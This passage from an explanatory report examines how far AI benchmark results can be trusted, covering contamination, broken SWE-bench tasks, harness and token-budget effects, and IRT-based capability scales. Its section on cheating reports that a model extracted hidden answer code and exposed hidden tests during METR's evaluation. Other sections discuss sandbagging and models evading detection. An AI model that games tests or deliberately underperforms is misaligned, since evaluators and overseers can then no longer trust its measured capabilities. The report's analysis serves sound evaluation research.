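Bean and colleagues examined how often designers deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to discard papers that were clearly off the subject, which left 522. Human reviewers then kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The 29 reviewers answered a standard set of questions about each paper's phenomenon, task, metric and claims.

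Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. However, 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. For 12.3%, the designers took all their questions from readily available data, without trying to represent a wider set of possible questions. Just over half (53.4%) gave some evidence or argument that the benchmark was valid, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, the minimum that Cronbach and Meehl's account would require.

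Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. If a model solves 80% of 500 independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such models' scores, treated as independent, is about 2.5 points. A lead of one or two points could therefore easily be luck, but readers can't see this in a results table without margins of error.

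The review has its own weaknesses. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample excludes benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. The reviewers also assessed what the papers reported, so a benchmark might be good even if its authors never defended it. For example, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics despite several omissions, but they doubt that its scores measure logical reasoning in general.

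### An attempt to quantify validity

Kearns, who also worked on the review, tried to check validity from the scores themselves. The usual tool in psychology is a latent factor model:

x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of one test-taker's scores, f is a shorter list of underlying abilities, L is how strongly each test depends on each ability, and e is the error specific to each test. If two mathematics tests depend heavily on the same ability and a geography test does not, that is evidence that the mathematics tests share something the geography test doesn't measure.

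Unlike people, language models tend to do better at almost everything when they are bigger. Kearns suspected that the general ability found in earlier studies mostly reflected size, and built a "structured capabilities model" in which abilities depend partly on the logarithm of the number of parameters. It also replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve from item response theory that allows for guessing. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 downloadable models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects.

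Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.64. After Kearns removed the effect of size, the average was still 0.48, so size explains only part of the pattern. In the ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, while in the structured model the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that size produced the illusion of a single general ability.

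Kearns's own results give a reason to doubt this. A version without information about size, but with the S-shaped curve, divided the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. The structured model scored better on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity, but the version without size fitted the data more closely.

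Kearns also tested prediction by hiding one of the 19 tasks and estimating each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task to learn how those abilities related to it, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model and 1.473 for an existing method that also summarises scores on other tasks. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task about sequences of events. The experiment demonstrates a useful way to test a claim about validity, but it doesn't establish that the structured model identifies capabilities better than the existing method.

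### Two programming benchmarks under inspection

Correlations cannot show that a particular question is unfair, so someone has to read the questions. SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks that CAISI used on DeepSeek V4 Pro, takes its problems from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, then edits the code. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken. To make the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version, and kept 500.

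OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second inspection, which covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the bug report, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the problem description didn't include. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three faults.

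The 59.4% figure is easy to misquote because it doesn't cover the whole benchmark. It applies only to problems that OpenAI selected because a strong model often failed them, and flaws were bound to be more common there. The flawed problems number 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark, which is still a serious defect when measuring the strongest models. If no model could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. Progress had slowed over the previous six months, perhaps partly because few fair problems were left to solve.

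OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Frontier models' success rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a similar inspection and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the share at about 30%. Neither review covered tasks the filter had not flagged, so the true share could be higher.

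Besides overly strict tests and missing requirements, OpenAI found two new kinds of fault: misleading instructions and tests so incomplete that a partial repair could pass. The engineers named incomplete tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the whole benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Unlike overly strict tests, which lower scores, incomplete tests raise them.

The flaws did not always hold models back. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 72.6%. A model that scored 80.3% must also have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of the benchmark, or 14.4% on the engineers' count. The score does not show whether it passed them through incomplete tests, good guesses about hidden requirements or prior knowledge of the answers.

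### Contamination

The best-known threat to a benchmark is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or material that gives away the answers. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its staff had judged almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required a setting named `edit_only` that the problem didn't mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software.

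To check whether other models had seen the benchmark's problems during training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem in some cases. Google's model recited the changed lines of code when given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it during training. That goes somewhat further than the evidence, which shows that all three models had seen some of the problems but doesn't measure how many points each gained as a result. OpenAI also competes with Anthropic and Google.

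Flawed tests and contamination make each other worse. When a test requires an arbitrary function name, a model that has never seen the problem has little chance of guessing it, while one that has seen the answer may remember it. These unfair problems therefore measure whether a model has seen the answer more than its skill.

A developer can contaminate a benchmark without copying any of its questions. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, describe developers choosing training examples that closely resemble the tasks in a well-known programming benchmark, which has much the same effect as memorisation. Bean and colleagues add that when a whole field works for years to raise one score, the methods that survive are those that suit that test, even if nobody acts in bad faith. Models can also find answers during the test itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30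 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the software projects' records of past changes.

### What private questions cure

Test makers can guard against contamination by keeping questions private, as the ARC Prize Foundation does with some of its puzzles. Private questions also help expose contamination in public ones. When researchers wrote new problems similar to those in GSM8K, models did significantly worse on them, which suggests that the models had seen the originals. A gap between public and private results can change estimates of how far open models trail closed ones.

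A benchmark's secrecy depends on who holds the questions. In December 2024, OpenAI advertised its o3 model's results on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from experts. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation, and Epoch AI and OpenAI had agreed to keep this quiet until the model's release. They also say that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its newest model on the problems. Branford and Kraft give no evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement, so their claim that such behaviour invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation is too strong. But outsiders had to take the result on trust, and they did not know they were doing so.

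Testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to the developer, who could in principle keep them. With an open-weight model, the tester can avoid this risk by running the weights independently, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Secrecy also doesn't ensure that the tested model is the one people will use. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the company used different models for different benchmarks when it presented Llama 4 in 2025.

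Private questions can be as badly written as public ones, and fewer people can notice. Anyone can read the problem, the tests and the original fix in a public benchmark, so OpenAI could show that a test required a function name that wasn't in the problem. If a private benchmark had the same flaw, models would score lower and outsiders couldn't find out why. A reasonable compromise is to publish some questions for inspection, hold back others written in the same way, and have an independent group audit the private ones. Bean and colleagues recommend both holding back a set of questions and adding a canary string, which is distinctive text placed in the public files so that developers can find those files and remove them from their training data.

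### When an imperfect test is good enough

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a test doesn't need accurate scores to rank programs correctly, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy still shows which of two people weighs more. ImageNet provides the best evidence for this. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by the original method and retested well-known programs on them. Accuracy fell by about 11% to 14%, but the programs finished in the same order. Other researchers got similar results with different collections of images. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are poor evidence of absolute error rates but good evidence of which program is better.

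The reply holds if the flaws affect all the models about equally. Suppose a benchmark has 70 sound tasks and 30 broken ones that a model can pass only if it was trained on the answers. Model A solves 80% of the sound tasks and model B solves 70%. If neither was trained on any of the answers, A scores 56 and B scores 49, so both scores are too low but the order is right. If B was trained on the answers to half of the broken tasks, it scores 64 and overtakes A, although it is worse at programming. Rankings are therefore least reliable when they compare models from developers whose training data differ in unknown ways.

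Benchmark rankings are unreliable when models score close together. On ImageNet, the order of the models held up under several scoring rules, but the gaps between them shrank when experts gave each photograph every label that fitted it. If a benchmark has bad questions, a difference of a few points between top-scoring models may come entirely from those questions.

A benchmark can rank models correctly without establishing how capable any of them is. One model may be better than another at finding security flaws even if neither can break into a well-defended network. A benchmark that is good enough for choosing between two products may therefore be unfit for a rule that takes effect when a model reaches a stated capability, because such a rule depends on the score accurately reflecting that capability.

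An imperfect test can help predict performance on other tasks, but it is a much better guide to similar work than to unfamiliar work. In Kearns's experiment, predictions based on scores from other tasks beat predictions based on model size alone for all 19 hidden tasks. But the correlation between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.93, for two that both involve recalling details from a list, to 0.11, for answering questions about sport and working out who is lying.

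Anyone with a particular use in mind can test whether benchmark scores predict performance on it. For example, a company that wants a model to fill in tax forms could give several models forms whose correct answers it already knows, and see whether the models with higher scores on a reasoning benchmark make fewer mistakes. If they do, the benchmark is a reasonable way to choose among similar models for that job, whether or not it measures reasoning.

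## How tools, budgets and safeguards change the result

A company that tests models on its own tax forms still has to decide which instructions to give them, which tools to allow and how long to let them work. Those decisions can change a model's score by more than the difference between two rival models' scores.

### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much the harness can matter. The games come without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and goal by experimenting. The score compares how many actions the player needs with how many human players needed. In September 2026, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, on games it keeps private. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, both published on the same day.

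The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Astra could carry written notes from one move to the next, but it lost the rest of its reasoning. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier parts of a long conversation (compaction).

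The choice of harness affected Astra's scores more than the amount of reasoning did. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapter. The lowest adapter score came with reasoning effort set to "none". The best adapter run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best Standard run.

OpenAI had already investigated why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly at these games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor results to two features of the official harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time, and it deleted the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI reran the public games with retained reasoning and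 compaction, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its explanation is convincing, and ARC Prize's later results for Astra support it. Retained reasoning and compaction are general features that OpenAI also uses in its products, and neither contains information about the games. ARC Prize still has good reasons to keep the Standard harness. The harness provides everything needed to solve each game and leaves the model to select what to remember, which ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to do. A shared interface also lets readers compare companies' models under the same conditions.

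Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. After Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage made this mistake and points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol, compared with nearly thirteen times in the mismatched comparison.

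The harness affects other models' programming scores as well as those of Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. It recommends comparing models with a standard harness, and using leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do. Customising the harness for each model makes comparison harder, because testers may keep adjusting it until the score on that benchmark goes up.

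Prompt wording usually matters less on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and randomness settings. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the benchmark has only 198 questions, and repeated runs with identical settings varied by a similar amount.

### Budgets and repeated attempts

An agent uses tokens to read files, plan, act and check its work, and the tester has to decide how many to allow. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that testers should report a curve of scores at different token budgets. On two programming benchmarks, raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens increased performance by about 25%. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's set of computer-security challenges were solved only with a budget of at least ten million tokens.

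The budget has an even larger effect on estimates of how long a task a model can complete. AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the strongest models have an 80% success rate on security tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. AISI gave the longest task in the set as 12 hours in May 2026, so the higher estimate extends beyond anything tested and needs caution. The budget also changed the apparent speed of progress. Newer models made better use of extra tokens, and the trend over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

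A low token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that if a task would take a skilled person ten times as long, an agent needs about five to ten times as many tokens (a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0). AISI estimates that a simulated attack on a company network would take an expert 20 hours, and no model could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Extra tokens bring diminishing returns. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a model gains three points per doubling, a twentyfold larger budget adds about 13 points. Runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. That is affordable for one task, but the total grows quickly when a tester runs many tasks several times each.

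More computation doesn't improve results on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and do little when feedback is weak or absent.

Readers also need to know how a tester counts tokens. CAISI adds together all the output tokens, 23% of the unique input tokens and 2% of the total input tokens. The total includes text the model reads again at every step. Suppose an agent writes 300,000 tokens and reads 500,000 unique tokens, but repeated reading brings its total input to 20 million. By CAISI's count, it has used 815,000 tokens and is within a limit of one million. A tester who added total input and output would count 20.3 million.

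A tester can spend the same budget on one long attempt or several short ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that repeated submissions broadly improved performance, while the value of larger budgets, outside feedback and parallel attempts varied by benchmark. In some tests the model received minimal feedback about whether its answers were correct, which an attacker would also get but many ordinary users would not.

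Scores also depend on how repeated attempts are counted. If a model solves each task in exactly one of five attempts, its average success rate is 20%, but it has solved 100% of the tasks at least once. AISI reports the average over five attempts for its security tasks, so those scores understate what a user could achieve in five attempts.

### When the model cheats

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) faced this problem when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Elsewhere, its trial submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests.

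| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

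Each way of scoring cheating has a weakness. Counting it as failure can underestimate a model's programming ability, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

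METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR also thinks the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A clearer ban on shortcuts might therefore change the estimated horizon without changing the model's programming ability. But extracting a hidden answer is evidence of a skill relevant to hacking, even if it shows nothing about whether the model can do the programming task.

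### Why a low score proves less than a high one

Elicitation means trying to get the best performance out of a model by improving prompts, adding tools, raising the budget and sometimes training the model further. A model that fails under one set of conditions may succeed under another, so a test normally gives a lower bound on capability. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the model could probably do better.

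The lower bound is reliable only if the successes are genuine. Memorised answers, incomplete tests and undetected cheating can push a score above what a model could achieve on similar new tasks. Luck can do the same, especially when someone runs a test many times and publishes only the best result.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* how companies look for the upper limit of a model's dangerous capabilities. They may test a version with reduced safety restrictions and train it further in the dangerous subject. They decide how much effort is enough by considering what realistic attackers could do with their money, skills and alternatives. The Forum also suggests treating results as valid for a limited time, because people often find better prompts and tools soon after a release.

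If a model fails a test because of a missing tool or a bad prompt, the failure is weak evidence about its capability, since those problems are easy to fix. A failure that persists across many prompts, tools and budgets is much better evidence of a real limit.

All this assumes that the model does as well as it can. AISI found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform, or sandbag, when prompted to. A model that can recognise a test might in principle do this unprompted. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, which makes a low score harder to trust, though it does not show that the model held back.

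Failing a test can be much weaker evidence that a model is incapable if capable models sometimes fail on purpose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an incapable model fails a test 99% of the time and a capable one fails it 5% of the time. The incapable model is then about 20 times as likely to fail. But if the capable model deliberately fails 40% of the time, its overall failure rate rises to 43%, and the incapable model is only 2.3 times as likely to fail. A pass would still be strong evidence of capability.

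Reading a model's written reasoning can help a tester find out whether it is deliberately underperforming, and OpenAI gave METR access to this reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR warns that if future models visibly misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. It adds that testing before release cannot determine whether this has happened without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

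### How CAISI tested an open model against closed ones

Open and closed models are difficult to test in the same way because testers have different access to them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI used the closed models through cloud services, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers.

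For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards switched off, unlike the publicly available versions. CAISI added no filters to GLM-5.2, because someone running it independently wouldn't have any. Every model kept the safeguards built into its weights, and CAISI did not test versions with those safeguards removed.

CAISI wanted to measure the most that the models could do, so switching off the filters was reasonable. That aim would also justify testing GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals removed, since anyone with the weights can remove them. CAISI acknowledges this vulnerability in its discussion of safeguards.

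The omission probably made little difference to the hacking results. In ExploitBench, one of CAISI's tests, models try to turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. CAISI checked ten of its tasks for refusals, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them. On the whole benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, and refusals are unlikely to explain gaps that large. Refusals could matter more in biology, where GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models.

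CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 at reduced precision, storing each weight as an 8-bit number instead of a 16-bit one. This technique, called quantization, halves the memory required but loses some detail. CAISI chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai appears to serve it to its own users. To check for damage, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics test. That check should catch serious errors, although exam questions might not reveal a fault that only affects long agent tasks.

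In mathematics, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. The prompt contains no mathematical help, but scores were 5–10% lower without it. On one set of competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 95.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 96.4%. A drop of 5 to 10 points for GLM-5.2 alone would have widened that gap from about 1 point to between 6 and 11. Using a developer's recommended prompt is a fair way to look for a model's best performance if the tester makes a similar effort for its rivals.

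### Hosts, hardware and vanished versions

CAISI had the equipment to run GLM-5.2, but many other testers and users pay a hosting company to run models for them. Epoch AI identifies the choice of host as the largest source of variation in results, especially for open models. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, and others limited output more strictly than advertised. When Epoch AI used gpt-oss on Amazon's service through an intermediary, the reasoning setting did not reach the model, so it performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Hosts also did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with established models.

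Artificial Analysis (2026) measured this loss by comparing hosted models with reference copies that it ran on its own servers. The most restrictive hosts of GLM-5.2 scored half as much as the reference copy or less on a set of hard academic questions, because they stopped the model before it had finished reasoning. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on a test of using software tools, while the reference copy scored 37%. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, matched the reference copy.

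Faulty hosting can distort comparisons between a model's scores on public and private benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that testers may avoid a developer's own service when they use private questions, because other hosts often give better guarantees about data security. If those hosts run an open model badly, it will do worse on the private questions even if its developer never trained on the public ones. A lower score on private questions is therefore stronger evidence of contamination when the tester has checked that the host runs the model properly.

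Few people who download the largest open-weight models can avoid using a hosting service. Artificial Analysis ran each of its reference copies on eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips, according to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*. Even at four bits per weight, the 1.6 trillion weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro would take up 800 gigabytes. Users can rent suitable machines, pay a host, or choose a smaller model. The software developer Simon Willison has complained that even knowing a hosted model's precision isn't necessarily enough to predict its performance.

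Outsiders cannot keep a copy of a closed model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that results from a closed model apply reliably only to the version tested. It cites a test of identifying prime numbers, on which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are now unavailable, so nobody can repeat the test on them. Hidden instructions, filters and other components also make it hard to tell how much of a result comes from the model itself.

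A tester can keep the exact version of an open-weight model and run it independently of any commercial service. Michaelov and colleagues nevertheless accept closed models for existence proofs, which show that at least one system can do a task. A well-documented success remains evidence after the developer withdraws the model, but testers can no longer check whether a better prompt would have changed a failed result.

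### Ordinary users and determined users

Much of the disagreement about test conditions comes from confusing what an ordinary user gets from a system with the most a determined user could get from it, even though the two require different tests.

| Condition | To measure what an ordinary user gets | To estimate the most a determined user could get |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Leave them as the public receives them | Remove them from an open-weight model, and try to get past those of a closed one |
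| Harness and prompt | Use a common product and typical instructions | Search for the combination that works best |
| Token budget | Use a normal amount for the task | Raise it until the score levels off or the user's money runs out |
| Attempts | Allow one or a few | Allow many, if the user can recognise success |
| Hosting | Use the services that people actually use | Use a carefully checked copy |
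| Further training | None | Include what the user could afford, where access permits it |

CAISI's assessment falls between these two columns. CAISI tested the closed models with their filters switched off, so they may have been more helpful than the public versions. It tested GLM-5.2 in a form closer to what someone running it independently would get, but did not remove its refusals, train it further or raise its budget until the scores levelled off. The results are useful for comparing what Z.ai and its American rivals have built, but less useful for judging what an attacker could do with each model, because an attacker would face the closed models' filters and could alter the open model.

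AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that its set-up probably slightly underestimated open models, because AISI made no special effort to optimise their performance. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a security task, but a few retries were enough to get past the refusal. Counting every first refusal as a failure would have understated what the model could do for a user who kept trying.

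*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends comparing models at matched computing budgets, but a user with a fixed sum to spend can buy more attempts with a cheaper model. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The price of one Opus run would pay for about 71 DeepSeek runs. The extra runs would help if DeepSeek's model sometimes succeeds by chance, but would achieve little if it always gets stuck at the same step.

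## Turning test scores into a scale of capability

Testers who agree on a harness, a budget and a host still get a separate percentage for each benchmark. These scores may show that one model beat another on most tests. But claims that a model is "twice as capable" as another, or that progress is speeding up, require more than a ranking, because they concern the size of the gaps between models.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

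An ordinal scale only puts things in order. Places in a race are ordinal, because the runner in second place could be a tenth of a second or a minute behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the thing being measured. The rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same as the rise from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is just the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one value twice another.

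| Scale | Example | Claim about AI that it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Places in a race | Model A is more capable than model B |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Models improved more this year than last year |
| Ratio | Kelvin | Model A is twice as capable as model B |

Benchmark scores are a ratio scale for the number of tasks solved, since a model that scores 40% has solved twice as many as one that scores 20%, but not for the ability behind the answers. Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. A score of zero doesn't imply complete inability either, and scores may level off near 100% only because the test has no harder questions. The value of a given rise in score also depends on the job. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent may matter more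 than everything before it, whereas a system that occasionally makes a scientific breakthrough could be very valuable even if it usually fails.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* therefore recommends treating benchmarks that mix many kinds of task as loose rankings or collections of milestones, rather than drawing trend lines through their scores. Researchers who want more than a ranking usually turn to item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams. It estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, so a model that has taken only hard tests need not look worse than one that has taken only easy ones.

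### CAISI's one-parameter model

CAISI uses the simplest version of the theory, in which a model's chance of solving a task is

p = σ(θ − δ).

Here θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is again the S-shaped logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Statisticians call this a one-parameter model because tasks in it differ only in difficulty. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicted results well.

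The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves a task 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Under CAISI's formula, the odds are e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty δ cancels out and the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). A given gap in capability therefore multiplies the odds by the same amount on every task, so the scale has equal intervals if the formula is right.

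Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with an opponent in place of the task. CAISI converts θ into similar points, so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. The odds ratio for any gap is therefore 10^(gap/400).

In CAISI's table from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800. With a gap of 460 points, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task should be 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's should be about 14 to 1, a success rate of 93%. On an easier task that DeepSeek's model solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 99% of the time. The same 460 points can mean a lead of 43 percentage points or 9, depending on how hard the task is.

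Each rating has a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the margin for the gap is about 40 points, and the odds ratio could be from about 11 to 18. That range accounts for error in fitting the model to the results, but not for how the gap might change with another set of benchmarks or another formula.

### Why the averages show a smaller gap

Odds ratios calculated directly from the two models' average scores on individual benchmarks are all much lower than 14.

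| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Odds ratio from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 1.0 |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 74% | 1.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
| PortBench | 78% | 44% | 4.5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (computer security) | 71% | 32% | 5.2 |

On the other three benchmarks in CAISI's table, both models score at least 90%, so rounding can change the ratio a lot. GPT-5.5 scores 100% on one of them, which would make the ratio infinite.

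Averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty shrinks the odds ratio between two models. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, and the weaker model solves 99%, 50% and 1% of them. A model with 14 times the odds of solving each task would solve 99.9%, 93% and 12%. The weaker model averages 50% and the stronger one about 69%, an odds ratio of only 2.2. Both models pass nearly all the easy tasks and fail most of the hard ones, so the difference between them shows up mainly on the medium tasks.

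The shrinkage explains why an odds ratio of 14 is compatible with modest differences in average scores, but not why the ratio varies so much between benchmarks. PUMaC has 55 problems, and each model missed about two. Most may have been too easy to separate the models, and the few misses may have come from chance or faulty questions. DeepSeek's model may also be closer to GPT-5.5 in mathematics than in computer security. In that case, 460 points is a compromise between the two subjects, and the predicted 93% would be too high for mathematics and too low for security.

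The security result is also weaker evidence for item response theory than it appears. CAISI used the theory to fill in the missing part of DeepSeek's 32% score, so the score isn't a fully independent check.

### What a single rating hides

Claude Opus 4.6 has 999 points in the same table, 199 more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which corresponds to about three times the odds. Yet DeepSeek's model scored higher on FrontierScience and all three mathematics benchmarks, while Opus was well ahead in security, abstract puzzles and PortBench. On these results, someone who wanted help with competition mathematics would have no reason to prefer the higher-rated model.

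The overall rating depends on CAISI's decision to weight five domains equally, however many benchmarks each contains. More weight on mathematics would narrow the gap between Opus and DeepSeek's model, and more weight on security would widen it. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 used a different mix of benchmarks, and those it lists include no test of abstract reasoning, so the overall ratings from May and July covered different things. In July, CAISI also fitted a separate scale for security. GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2 on the overall scale and with the newer Opus 4.6 on the security scale.

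### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a longer period and many more benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which represents a model's score on a whole benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D)).

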